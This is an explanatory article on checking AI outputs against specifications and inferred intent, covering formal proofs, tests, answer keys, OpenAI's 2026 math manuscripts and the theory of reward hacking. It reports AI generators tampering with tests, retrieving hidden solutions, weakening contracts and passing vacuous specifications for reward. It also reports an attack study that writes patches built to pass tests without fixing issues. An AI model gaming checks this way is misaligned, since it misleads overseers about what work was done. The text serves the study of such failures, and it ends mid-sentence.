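# Checking AI outputs with and without a model of what people meant

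## What a validator checks, and what it means to model intent

Validating an AI output means deciding whether it is acceptable to the person who asked for it. That person makes a *request*, and the AI system, or *generator*, returns an *output*. A *validator*, which may be a program, another AI model, a human reader or a whole procedure, then accepts, rejects or scores the output. The *intent* is what the person wanted, including anything they left unsaid.

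Much of the difficulty comes from what people leave unsaid. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list. The *specification*, an explicit criterion fixed before the check, requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a mathematical proof will confirm that it does. The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The difference between what a specification allows and what the person meant is the *specification gap*.

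Meaning can also be lost earlier, when a person turns an intent into a request. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes this problem in programming tasks built from real code changes on GitHub. What the maintainers wanted may depend on offline discussions or old project conventions that the written instruction leaves out, and the tests may then fail to match even the instruction. People often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the whole difference between what a user means and what a program does.

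### Three uses of a validator

A validator can act as a gate before use. For example, a company can run a test suite on a code change and block the change if a test fails. Developers also apply gates to the AI models themselves. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes "version acceptance", the step at which a team uses evaluation results to decide whether to keep a newly trained version.

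A validator can also select which of a generator's many outputs are worth keeping. The Qwen Team had an AI agent inspect and filter generated codebases, and training on the filtered examples worked better than training on a random sample of the same size.

The third use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For language models the score used to come mainly from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models after their initial training on text, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function pays a fixed reward if the answer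 is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out the usual loop. For a prompt x the generator samples a group of responses y₁ … y_G. The checker compares each with a reference, such as an answer key or a test suite, and returns a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives each response an "advantage":

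Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / (std(r₁ … r_G) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight responses pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, and training makes the passing ones more likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The reward carries no information about why a response passed, so a wrong answer that slips through gets the same push as a right one.

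### The two kinds of check in symbols

Write S(x) for the set of outputs that the specification allows for request x. A *model-free check* accepts output y exactly when

y ∈ S(x).

Nothing in this computation refers to the person. Whoever wrote the specification presumably had someone's wishes in mind, but they did that thinking before the check ran.

Now write I(x) for the set of outputs that would meet the intent. Nobody can read this set off directly, so a validator that wants to use it has to estimate it from data D about people, such as their past ratings, comparisons or corrections. A *model-based check* accepts y when

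P(y ∈ I(x) | x, D) ≥ t

for some threshold t. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If accepting a bad output costs a, rejecting a good one costs b, and the estimated probability is p, then accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and rejecting has an expected cost of pb. Accepting is the cheaper choice when p is at least a/(a + b). Where a wrong acceptance costs nine times as much as a wrong rejection, t should be 0.9. (Many learned validators return a score with no clear reading as a probability, and then the threshold is a cut-off on the score.)

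Suppose a user asks for a list of names "in order", in a setting where four in five users have wanted surname order. A specification has to fix one ordering, and the check then passes every list in that order without indicating that the user may have wanted a different one. A model-based check would assign a probability of about 0.8 to surname order and 0.2 to first-name order. With a threshold of 0.9, it would accept neither, which is a reasonable cue to ask the user.

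The estimate is only as good as the link between D and what people want. Records about people mostly show what they approved of, which can differ from what they prefer. One example of a human model in *Thoughts on Human Models* is a highly accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no to described outcomes. The paper describes the risk that a system could overfit to people's approval and break the link between that approval and their actual preferences.

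### The criterion and the checker are separate choices

Validators differ in whether their criterion is fixed in advance or inferred, and in whether an ordinary program or a trained network applies it. People often treat these two distinctions as one when they compare validators, but all four combinations exist.

| | The checker is a program | The checker is a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **The criterion is fixed in advance** | A proof checker tests a proof against a stated theorem | A language model compares an answer with a reference answer |
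| **The criterion is inferred** | A language model drafts a specification from the request, and a prover tests the program against it | A reward model scores an output by how much people would prefer it |

The proof checker and the reward model are the cases most people have in mind. The other two cells cause the confusion.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check whether a generator's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. Hand-written rules fail on pairs such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a language model can often identify as equal. A language model used for grading is an *LLM judge*, one kind of *learned validator* (a validator that is itself a trained neural network). Here the judge doesn't need to estimate what the person who posed the problem wanted, because the reference answer already specifies it. The check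 therefore counts as model-free, since it uses no model of intent, even though a language model carries it out.

In the opposite case, a program applies an inferred criterion. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) has language models translate a plain-language description of a function into a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. An automatic verifier then tests code against the contract. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which a language model proposes a formal candidate and a sound checker filters or scores it. The danger is that code can pass against a weak or vacuous specification that doesn't capture the behaviour people intended. All the guessing about intent happens while the model drafts the specification, and the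 checker cannot correct a misreading afterwards.

Some validators fall between applying a fixed criterion and inferring what people meant. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies "semi-verifiable" rewards, for which a language model scores a response 0 or 1 on each criterion in a written rubric. Criteria have positive weights for things the response should do and negative weights for things it should avoid, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. The rubric is written before the check begins, but an item such as "explains the risks clearly" (an invented example) still requires the judge to estimate what a reader would find clear. The judge has to infer more when an item leaves more open, so the difference between a fixed and an inferred criterion is a matter of degree.

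In the definitions above, the model is always a model of the person, but the field also uses "model-based" for validators that do not estimate what people want. In the literature on verifiable rewards, validators are called "verifiers", and "model-based verifier" usually means only that the checker is a network. Gupta and Joshi apply the term to language models that judge a response against a reference, and Huang and colleagues contrast it with "rule-based". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses "model-based" for a reward model trained on human preferences or labels. "Model-free" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it describes an algorithm that learns without a model of how its environment will respond to its actions. GRPO is model-free in that sense whether its rewards come from unit tests or from a reward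 model.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A validator can make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* passes an output that does not meet the intent, and a *false rejection* fails one that does. Gupta and Joshi write the corresponding rates as

ρ⁺ = P(accept | the output is bad) and ρ⁻ = P(reject | the output is good).

Gupta and Joshi collect measurements by Cai and colleagues of two validators on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Whether a checker is a program or a network does not determine which way it errs. Unit tests, for example, are programs, and they often let incorrect code through. Gupta and Joshi's reading of 58 studies is that the direction of error depends on what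 a checker tests and who built it.

How far to trust an acceptance depends on both these rates and how often the generator is right. Suppose the validator accepts 5% of bad outputs (ρ⁺) and rejects 10% of good ones (ρ⁻). A generator that succeeds on 5% of hard problems produces 50 good outputs in a thousand, of which 45 pass, and 950 bad ones, of which about 48 pass. More than half of the accepted outputs are bad. If the generator succeeds 80% of the time, the same validator passes 720 good outputs and 10 bad ones.

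Whether a validator has wrongly accepted an output depends on what counts as "good", and Gupta and Joshi point out that this definition is already a choice. Studies usually take it to mean a correct final answer. If the person also wanted sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance, although most published figures would record it as a success. Error rates measured against an answer key can therefore understate how often validators accept outputs that don't meet the person's intent.

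### Verification and validation

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, and they still use the distinction Boehm (1984) drew in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his version as two questions: "am I building the product right?" for *verification* and "am I building the right product?" for *validation*. A model-free check does verification, while a model-based check tries to automate validation by replacing the client with an estimate of the client.

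In his 1979 survey of the profession, *Software Engineering*, Boehm wrote that someone who turns an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program has not fully met their responsibility. He described an order-processing project whose team did structured programming very well but spent too little effort defining what the system as a whole was for. As a result, users found it more frustrating and error-prone than the cumbersome manual system it replaced. He also reported that requirements changed by 25% during development on the average project at one IBM software organisation. A specification that was accurate when written may therefore no longer match what people want by the time someone checks a program against it.

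The distinction also applies to formal proof. In *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Collofello (1988) reports the testing researcher Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another. A proof does not support the claim that a product is correct unless the formal specification exactly reflects what the user expects. For example, the benchmark that Amster and colleagues built contains 182 defective examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and all of them pass verification. The example set they drew on required its defects to pass, so the figure shows that such cases are easy to construct but not how often they arise in practice.

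### Where a check can fail

A passed check shows what it is supposed to show only if several other things, together called the *trusted base*, are in order. For checks run by a program, Zhang and colleagues name three conditions, and a check can fail if any of them is not met.

A check has to run properly. A test may fail because a software package was missing or an outside service was down, and the validator then records a rejection that has nothing to do with the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a valid negative verdict from a check that failed to reach a verdict, and some training systems discard the affected runs.

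The criterion has to be adequate to the task. The empty list passes only because the specification left something out. The check itself runs correctly, so better hardware or a more careful prover would not change the result.

The check also needs protection from the generator. An AI agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to rewrite the tests or find the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. The Qwen Team reviewed one of its models' attempts at programming tasks during training, in an environment the team had already hardened against leaks. About 60% of all attempts passed the tests. The model tampered with the tests in 3.7% of attempts, and 47% of those passed. It retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. The lower pass rate with tampering is only a correlation, and weak evidence that tampering doesn't help an agent pass, because an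 agent may well start tampering when it is already stuck.

The last two conditions are harder to distinguish with a learned validator. The network takes the output it is judging as input, so a generator can influence the verdict without changing any files. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which LLM judges approved a response consisting only of a colon. One could describe that as a poor criterion or as interference with the checker, but either way it is a false acceptance. A generator that learns to produce such outputs for their score is *reward hacking*, which means raising the validator's score without doing what the person wanted.

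## Checking against a specification written in advance

A formal check is the strictest kind of model-free check. A computer accepts an output only if a proof shows that the output meets its specification. If someone asks an AI system for a program to "sort these customers", somebody has to translate that request into logic before a computer can formally check the program.

### Writing the specification

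The standard notation is the Hoare triple, which takes its name from the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

In a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, C is a program, the *precondition* P is what must be true before C runs, and the *postcondition* Q is what must be true when it finishes. The triple means that if P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. A program that never finishes satisfies every triple in this basic form, because it never reaches a point where Q could fail. Verification therefore usually also requires a proof that the program finishes.

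For the customers, write xs for the list the program receives, ys for the list it returns, and key(c) for whatever decides customer c's place. A first attempt might be:

P: every customer in xs has a surname

Q₁: for all positions i < j in ys, key(ys[i]) ≤ key(ys[j])

Q₁ is the requirement that the output be in order, which the empty list satisfies, as in the *claimcheck* example. A second clause closes that hole:

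Q₂: every customer record occurs in ys exactly as often as it occurs in xs

The specification now requires the output to be a permutation of the input. This rules out a program that returns an empty list when the input contains customers, and one that drops repeated records.

Q₁ and Q₂ would be enough for a textbook exercise, but they leave the main question open for the person with the customers, because nobody has yet defined the key. Suppose the customers are Zoe Adams, Bo Öberg, Ann Smith and Carl Smith. If the key is the first name, Ann comes first and Zoe last. If it is the surname, Adams comes first, but Öberg's place depends on the alphabet. An English reader would look under O, and a Swedish reader would look after Z. A programmer who doesn't think about this will often end up comparing numeric character codes, which puts Ö after every unaccented letter. It also puts "de Vries" after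 "Zimmer", because lower-case letters have higher codes than capitals. The two Smiths tie, so Q₁ allows them in either order. A user who had already arranged the list by date of last purchase may expect tied customers to stay in that order, which would require another clause.

Each of these decisions rests on a guess about the user. The writer adds Q₂ because people who ask for a sorted list don't want to lose customers, and chooses surnames because most offices look customers up that way. So the writer, whether a programmer or a language model, uses a model of intent, but the check does not. Once the sort key is set to the surname, compared by character code, a given program gets the same verdict whether its user works in London or Stockholm.

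### From the program to the proof obligations

Suppose the AI system returns a program that takes the customers from xs one at a time and inserts each into ys, just behind the last customer whose key is no greater than theirs. Nobody can run the program on every possible list, so a verifier derives *proof obligations* from the program and its specification. These are logical formulas that, if all true, establish the triple.

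The derivation follows a rule for each kind of instruction. For an assignment, the verifier takes the condition that must hold afterwards and substitutes the new value into it. If a counter k must satisfy k ≤ n after the instruction k := k + 1, then k + 1 ≤ n must hold before it. Loops are harder, because the verifier cannot know how many times they will run. The rule for them needs a *loop invariant* I, a condition that is true every time the program arrives at the top of the loop:

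from {I and b} C {I}, conclude {I} while b do C {I and not b}

Here b is the condition for going round again. Whoever writes the program usually has to supply the invariant too. For a list of n customers, k of them already in place, b is k < n and a suitable invariant is "k ≤ n, ys is in order, and ys holds exactly the first k customers of xs". The obligations are then:

- At the start k is 0 and ys is empty, so the invariant must hold for an empty list. It does.
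- If the invariant holds before a pass, it must hold after it. Inserting a customer at the right place keeps ys in order and adds exactly one record.
- When the loop stops, the invariant must give Q₁ and Q₂. At that point k = n, so ys is in order and holds every customer.
- The program must never read a position that doesn't exist. It reads the next customer only while k < n.
- The loop must end. The number n − k shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero.

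*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts obligations into much the same groups and adds one for the preconditions of other procedures the program calls. For the program that always returns an empty list, the obligation from Q₁ is trivially true. The obligation from Q₂ amounts to "xs has the same records as the empty list", which is false for any non-empty customer file, so the verifier reports that it could not prove that obligation.

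### The kernel

Dafny checks whether the obligations are true by passing them to an SMT solver, a large program that automatically searches for a case in which a formula fails. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq instead require a complete formal proof, and a comparatively small program, the *kernel*, checks each step against the fixed rules of a logic. In Lean, the theorem is a type and the proof is a term, and the kernel computes whether the term has that type. Search tools and AI systems can generate the proof, but the kernel rejects it if any step is invalid, so a bug in those tools wastes time but does not lead the kernel to accept a false theorem.

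An AI system that gets a result wrong could also get the proof wrong, but Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that the proof assistant would then reject the proof. Kernels can have bugs, but people have put hundreds of PhD-years into Rocq, and a wrong proof would pass only if its error happened to match an undiscovered bug. Cook thinks it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing.

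That seems right for honest mistakes. It is less reassuring when developers train a generator on the kernel's verdicts over a very large number of attempts, because training reinforces any proof that passes, including one that passes only because of a bug in the kernel. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk.

Persuasive writing doesn't affect the kernel's verdict, because the kernel checks only the formal proof. It doesn't examine a confident introduction, a comment claiming that the next step is obvious, or a famous author's name, whereas an LLM judge reads the whole response. If the kernel is sound and the statement is fixed, a generator can pass the check only by supplying a valid proof. Persuasive writing can still influence the people who decide whether the formal statement matches the request.

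### What acceptance guarantees

If the verifier accepts the sorting program, then for every list that satisfies P, of any length, the program finishes and returns a list that satisfies Q₁ and Q₂. No number of tests could establish this. The guarantee depends on the trusted base, which includes the kernel, the translation from program to obligations, the compiler and hardware used to run the program, and the definitions inside the specification, such as the definition of the key. With Dafny, it also includes the SMT solver.

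The precondition has to be true of the real data as well. If a customer file contains a company, or a person with only one name, it violates P, and the proof guarantees nothing about the result. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook met a more serious case, in which formally verified collision-avoidance software was guaranteed only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need such software if everything flew like that. A specification for a machine in the physical world has to include a description of that world, and the proof applies only where that description is accurate.

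When the check runs, the specification must also still be the one that somebody asked for. Ma and colleagues, who train language models against a verifier, list ways a model can pass by changing what it has to prove. In the sorting example, it could delete Q₂, add "xs is empty" to P, or insert an instruction telling the verifier to assume that ys is a permutation of xs. Their training environment therefore runs its own audit of each submission, which compares the specification with the original and looks for any construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. A full proof with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores below zero, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2.

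With this reward, the share of unseen Dafny tasks where the model produced both a program and its proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, it reached 71.0%. Verifiers can therefore now serve as a training signal for fairly ordinary programs, if someone supplies the specification. But a person who wants to rely on the proof has to understand the whole specification, and the median length is 16 lines in the Dafny benchmark and 117 in SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real changes to Python projects.

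A proof also covers only the program it is about. SWE-Proof asks for proofs about a separate Python program that models the behaviour a repair should have. After training, the system succeeded on 100% of unseen tasks of this kind. When it also had to write the repair to the project, it passed the project's tests on 72.5% of issues. The two figures measure different work, but the gap is a reason not to treat a proof about the separate program as a proof about the project.

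### Tests and answer keys as weaker specifications

Most model-free checks involve no proof. A test suite is a specification too, but one that constrains the program on finitely many inputs:

S = { C : C(x₁) is acceptable, …, C(xₙ) is acceptable }

Suppose the office has three tests, and the formal specification compares surnames by character code. Each test is a short list of customers whose surnames are all different, capitalised and unaccented. Five programs would fare as follows.

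| Program | Q₁ alone | Q₁ and Q₂ | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| Sorts by character code but drops repeated records | passes | fails | passes |
| Returns stored answers for the test lists and an empty list for all others | passes | fails | passes |
| Sorts by character code | passes | passes | passes |
| Sorts with Öberg under O | fails | fails | passes |

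An English-speaking user probably wanted the program in the last row, but the strictest specification rejects it and accepts the program in the row above, which puts Öberg after Smith. One badly chosen definition therefore causes both a false rejection and a false acceptance, and a more rigorous proof would not correct either error.

The tests fail to catch two programs that Q₂ rules out. Passing the tests is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the tester chose the inputs. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs and the tester draws 100 inputs at random, the program passes all 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Getting that below 5% takes 299 tests. This calculation assumes that the program does not depend on the tests. The program with the stored answers does, so it passes every time even though it is wrong on nearly every list. A tester can also check outputs against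 Q₁ and Q₂ on thousands of random lists without working out the expected answers, but the result still covers only the lists tried.

A reference-answer checker is narrower again. It extracts the final answer from an output y, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a key a*:

accept y exactly when norm(final(y)) = norm(a*)

If the user had asked for the sorted list instead of a program, the answer key might be Zoe Adams, Bo Öberg, Ann Smith, Carl Smith. This key sorts Ö as O and puts Ann Smith before Carl Smith, whether or not anyone thought about those choices. The checker would fail a list with Carl before Ann even if the user didn't care about their order. The key covers only one case, and checking against it doesn't test how the generator arrived at the answer.

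An answer key requires someone to already know the answer, so it can't be used for unsolved problems. Even if a key existed for an open conjecture, a random guess of "true" or "false" would match it half the time. Mathematicians want a proof, so they have to check the proof itself.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the strongest recent use of formal checking on AI output. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model produced the 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after OpenAI posed it roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the Lean proofs cover "many of the proofs" and promises more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof.

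For those results, Lean settles whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The most striking example concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The new theorem is short:

for every complex number s with real part greater than 7/8, ζ(s) ≠ 0

The paper that proves the theorem is 199 pages long. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the argument and read the formal statement, which Leech and colleagues report is nine lines long. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, which they think leaves "little room for rigging". They also point to a separate replication of the check.

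Some statements are harder to read. Where the library lacks a concept, whoever formalises the theorem has to define it, and a mistake in the definition changes the theorem even though the proof still passes. The reader also has to check the hypotheses, because anything follows from hypotheses that contradict each other. Conventions can mislead too. Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula containing a quotient may hold in cases where a mathematician would call it meaningless. The reader should also confirm that the proof has no gaps, since Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and gives only a warning. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the repository listed a "sorry" count of zero for ten earlier results that OpenAI published in August. Four days after the October release,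 Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements match the original problems.

OpenAI makes much weaker claims about the results without Lean proofs. It warns in the repository that some of them "could have problems", according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The mathematicians who advised on the release stressed that their involvement was not an endorsement. By contrast, in August OpenAI had taken responsibility for the correctness of all ten proofs in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

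The warning soon proved justified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes it to outside experts. In ordinary mathematical writing, an error can spread this way to every paper that cites the faulty result. A complete Lean proof must prove everything it uses or explicitly state any borrowed result as an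 assumption.

Mathematicians' early assessments also distinguish between manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious, among the more than half that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

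Two of OpenAI's other results show why people have to compare the formal statement with the claim in words. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the Lean check does not support the paper's argument.

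The other dispute is over the statement that was proved. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia and a fierce critic of the announcement, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless further work establishes properties of the resulting theory. His objection would hold even if every step in the Lean proof were valid. The physicists OpenAI asked to examine the work have since published their assessments. According to Woit in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they mainly checked that the Lean statements match the claims in ordinary language.

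## How outputs pass a specification and miss the intent

The Yang–Mills dispute concerns one theorem, and specialists have read its formal statement closely, but most specifications never get such a reading. A developer who trains a generator on thousands of tasks relies on thousands of contracts, test suites and answer keys, and the generator makes many attempts at each task.

S(x) is the set of outputs that the specification allows, and I(x) is the set that would meet the intent. An output in S(x) but outside I(x) is a false acceptance, and one in I(x) but outside S(x) is a false rejection. A mismatch between the two sets does little harm as long as the generator has no reason to produce outputs that fall in only one of them. For example, a programmer trying to write a working sort may never notice that an empty list would also satisfy the specification.

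Training favours whichever members of S(x) the generator can reach most reliably, and on hard tasks those often miss the intent. Suppose that on a hard task 95% of a generator's responses are honest attempts, of which one in ten passes, and the other 5% take a shortcut that always passes without doing the job. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145. GRPO subtracts that average from each response's reward, so before division by the standard deviation, honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.045 and shortcuts have an advantage of +0.855. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common and honest attempts less common, even though about two thirds of the passing responses were honest. If honest attempts passed 99% of the time, the shortcut's advantage would be below 0.01.

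### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can rule this out in advance. They compare a *true reward*, which measures what the person wants, with a *proxy reward*, which training maximises in its place. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a generator's policy gives the probability of each output for each request. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

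J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from policy π to policy π′ then raises the score but makes the results worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Take a request with three possible outputs: a right answer, a wrong answer that the validator accepts, and a wrong answer that it rejects. The proxy pays 1, 1 and 0, while the true reward is 1, 0 and 0. Among generators that always return the same output, the two rewards never rank a pair in opposite ways, although each has a tie that the other breaks. Real generators return a mixture of outputs, and then a reversal is easy to construct:

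| | Right | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy π′ | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy and every policy that differs from it only by small changes in its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment behaves.

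Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions on a region with some volume don't increase in exactly the same direction, some step raises one and lowers the other. A pass-or-fail check on a single request is therefore unhackable only if S(x) and I(x) are the same set, a condition few specifications meet. One output that passes the specification but misses the intent is enough to make the check hackable. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

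Finite sets of policies are more forgiving, as the three fixed outputs suggest. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. (With only two policies, a proxy that ranks them must either agree with a true reward that ranks them or reverse it.)

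But a particular proxy may be unsafe even when a safe one exists. In an example from the 2022 paper, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only policies that training would never reach. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a standard closer to practice, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. A generator that learns some shortcuts but solves more tasks overall would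 not count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee by that standard for its repaired rewards. The 2022 theorem establishes that nearly every specification is hackable, but how much generators hack in practice is an empirical question, and the answer differs between proofs, tests and simpler checks.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

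A verifier rejects invalid proofs, so any gap between a verified program and what people meant must lie in what the contract requires. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a training run on Dafny tasks in which this gap became a serious problem. The generator had to complete programs to meet given contracts, using tasks drawn from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Code that compiled but did not verify earned partial credit, so these figures are not solution rates. Later in training, the reward on training tasks reached 75.2% while the held-out reward fell to 53.9%.

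Inspection of logged outputs then showed how the generator earned some of that reward. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero received full reward. In a task about the usable area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the generator called it. The verified programs were often very short, and they converged on a few templates as training went on. The inspection covered only five logged prompts, so it shows some ways to earn reward without doing the work but cannot establish how much of the 58.1% came from them.

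The two programs miss the intent in different ways. The one that returns zero is useless to everyone. The one that calls the helper gives the right area, which would satisfy a farmer who only wanted the number. But the developer wanted the generator to learn to write the algorithm, so a validator that accepts the helper call meets the farmer's intent but not the developer's.

A generator that may also edit the contract can weaken it. The audit by Ma and colleagues detects this by comparing the submitted contract with the original. They also count the proof obligations before the generator starts work, so it cannot earn partial credit by setting itself easy intermediate goals. Both defences depend on someone else having written an adequate contract. The contract for the cowbell problem, for example, would pass the comparison because nobody changed it. When the generator writes the contract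 from a plain-language request, there is no original contract, so a check for weakening has to compare the generator's contract with the request.

Formal mathematics has the same problem with statements that people wrote or translated. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. The computer could certify 398 of these as faults, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. The rest are warnings, such as a division with no guard against zero, and some of them are false alarms. Many of the versions are copies or revisions of one another, so dividing either number by 10,000 would not give an error rate.

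The faults can raise or lower a prover's score. One statement requires a proof of an inequality but omits the second half of the original problem, which was to determine when the two sides are equal, so a prover gets credit for half the work. An earlier version of a combinatorics problem had contradictory hypotheses, so any conclusion followed. Other statements are false as written, so even a perfect prover would fail them. This is often because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 is 0). On subsets they corrected, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects had both inflated and deflated provers' reported scores.

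One problem contained a mathematical error before anyone translated it into Lean. It gives a general solution to x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped. A faithful translation would preserve the mistake, and whoever corrects it has to work out what the problem's author meant to write.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

The best evidence on tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The generator reads the issue report and writes a code change, or *patch*, which passes if the project's tests pass. Each task also comes with a *gold patch*, the change the project's maintainers made.

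In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. An early version of the study found 14 vulnerable tasks, or 28.5%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey still gives that figure. Rajan later compared the model's patches with the gold patches and found that on three of the 14 tasks the model had written the real fix. The corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

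That mistake is instructive, because the study had itself accepted patches on inadequate evidence. A passing test run cannot show that a patch is wrong, any more than it can show that it is right. Rajan's later version runs each suspect patch and the gold patch on the same 6 to 12 further inputs and looks for differences. The result depends heavily on the attacker, and on whether a difference has to appear on a case that the issue describes:

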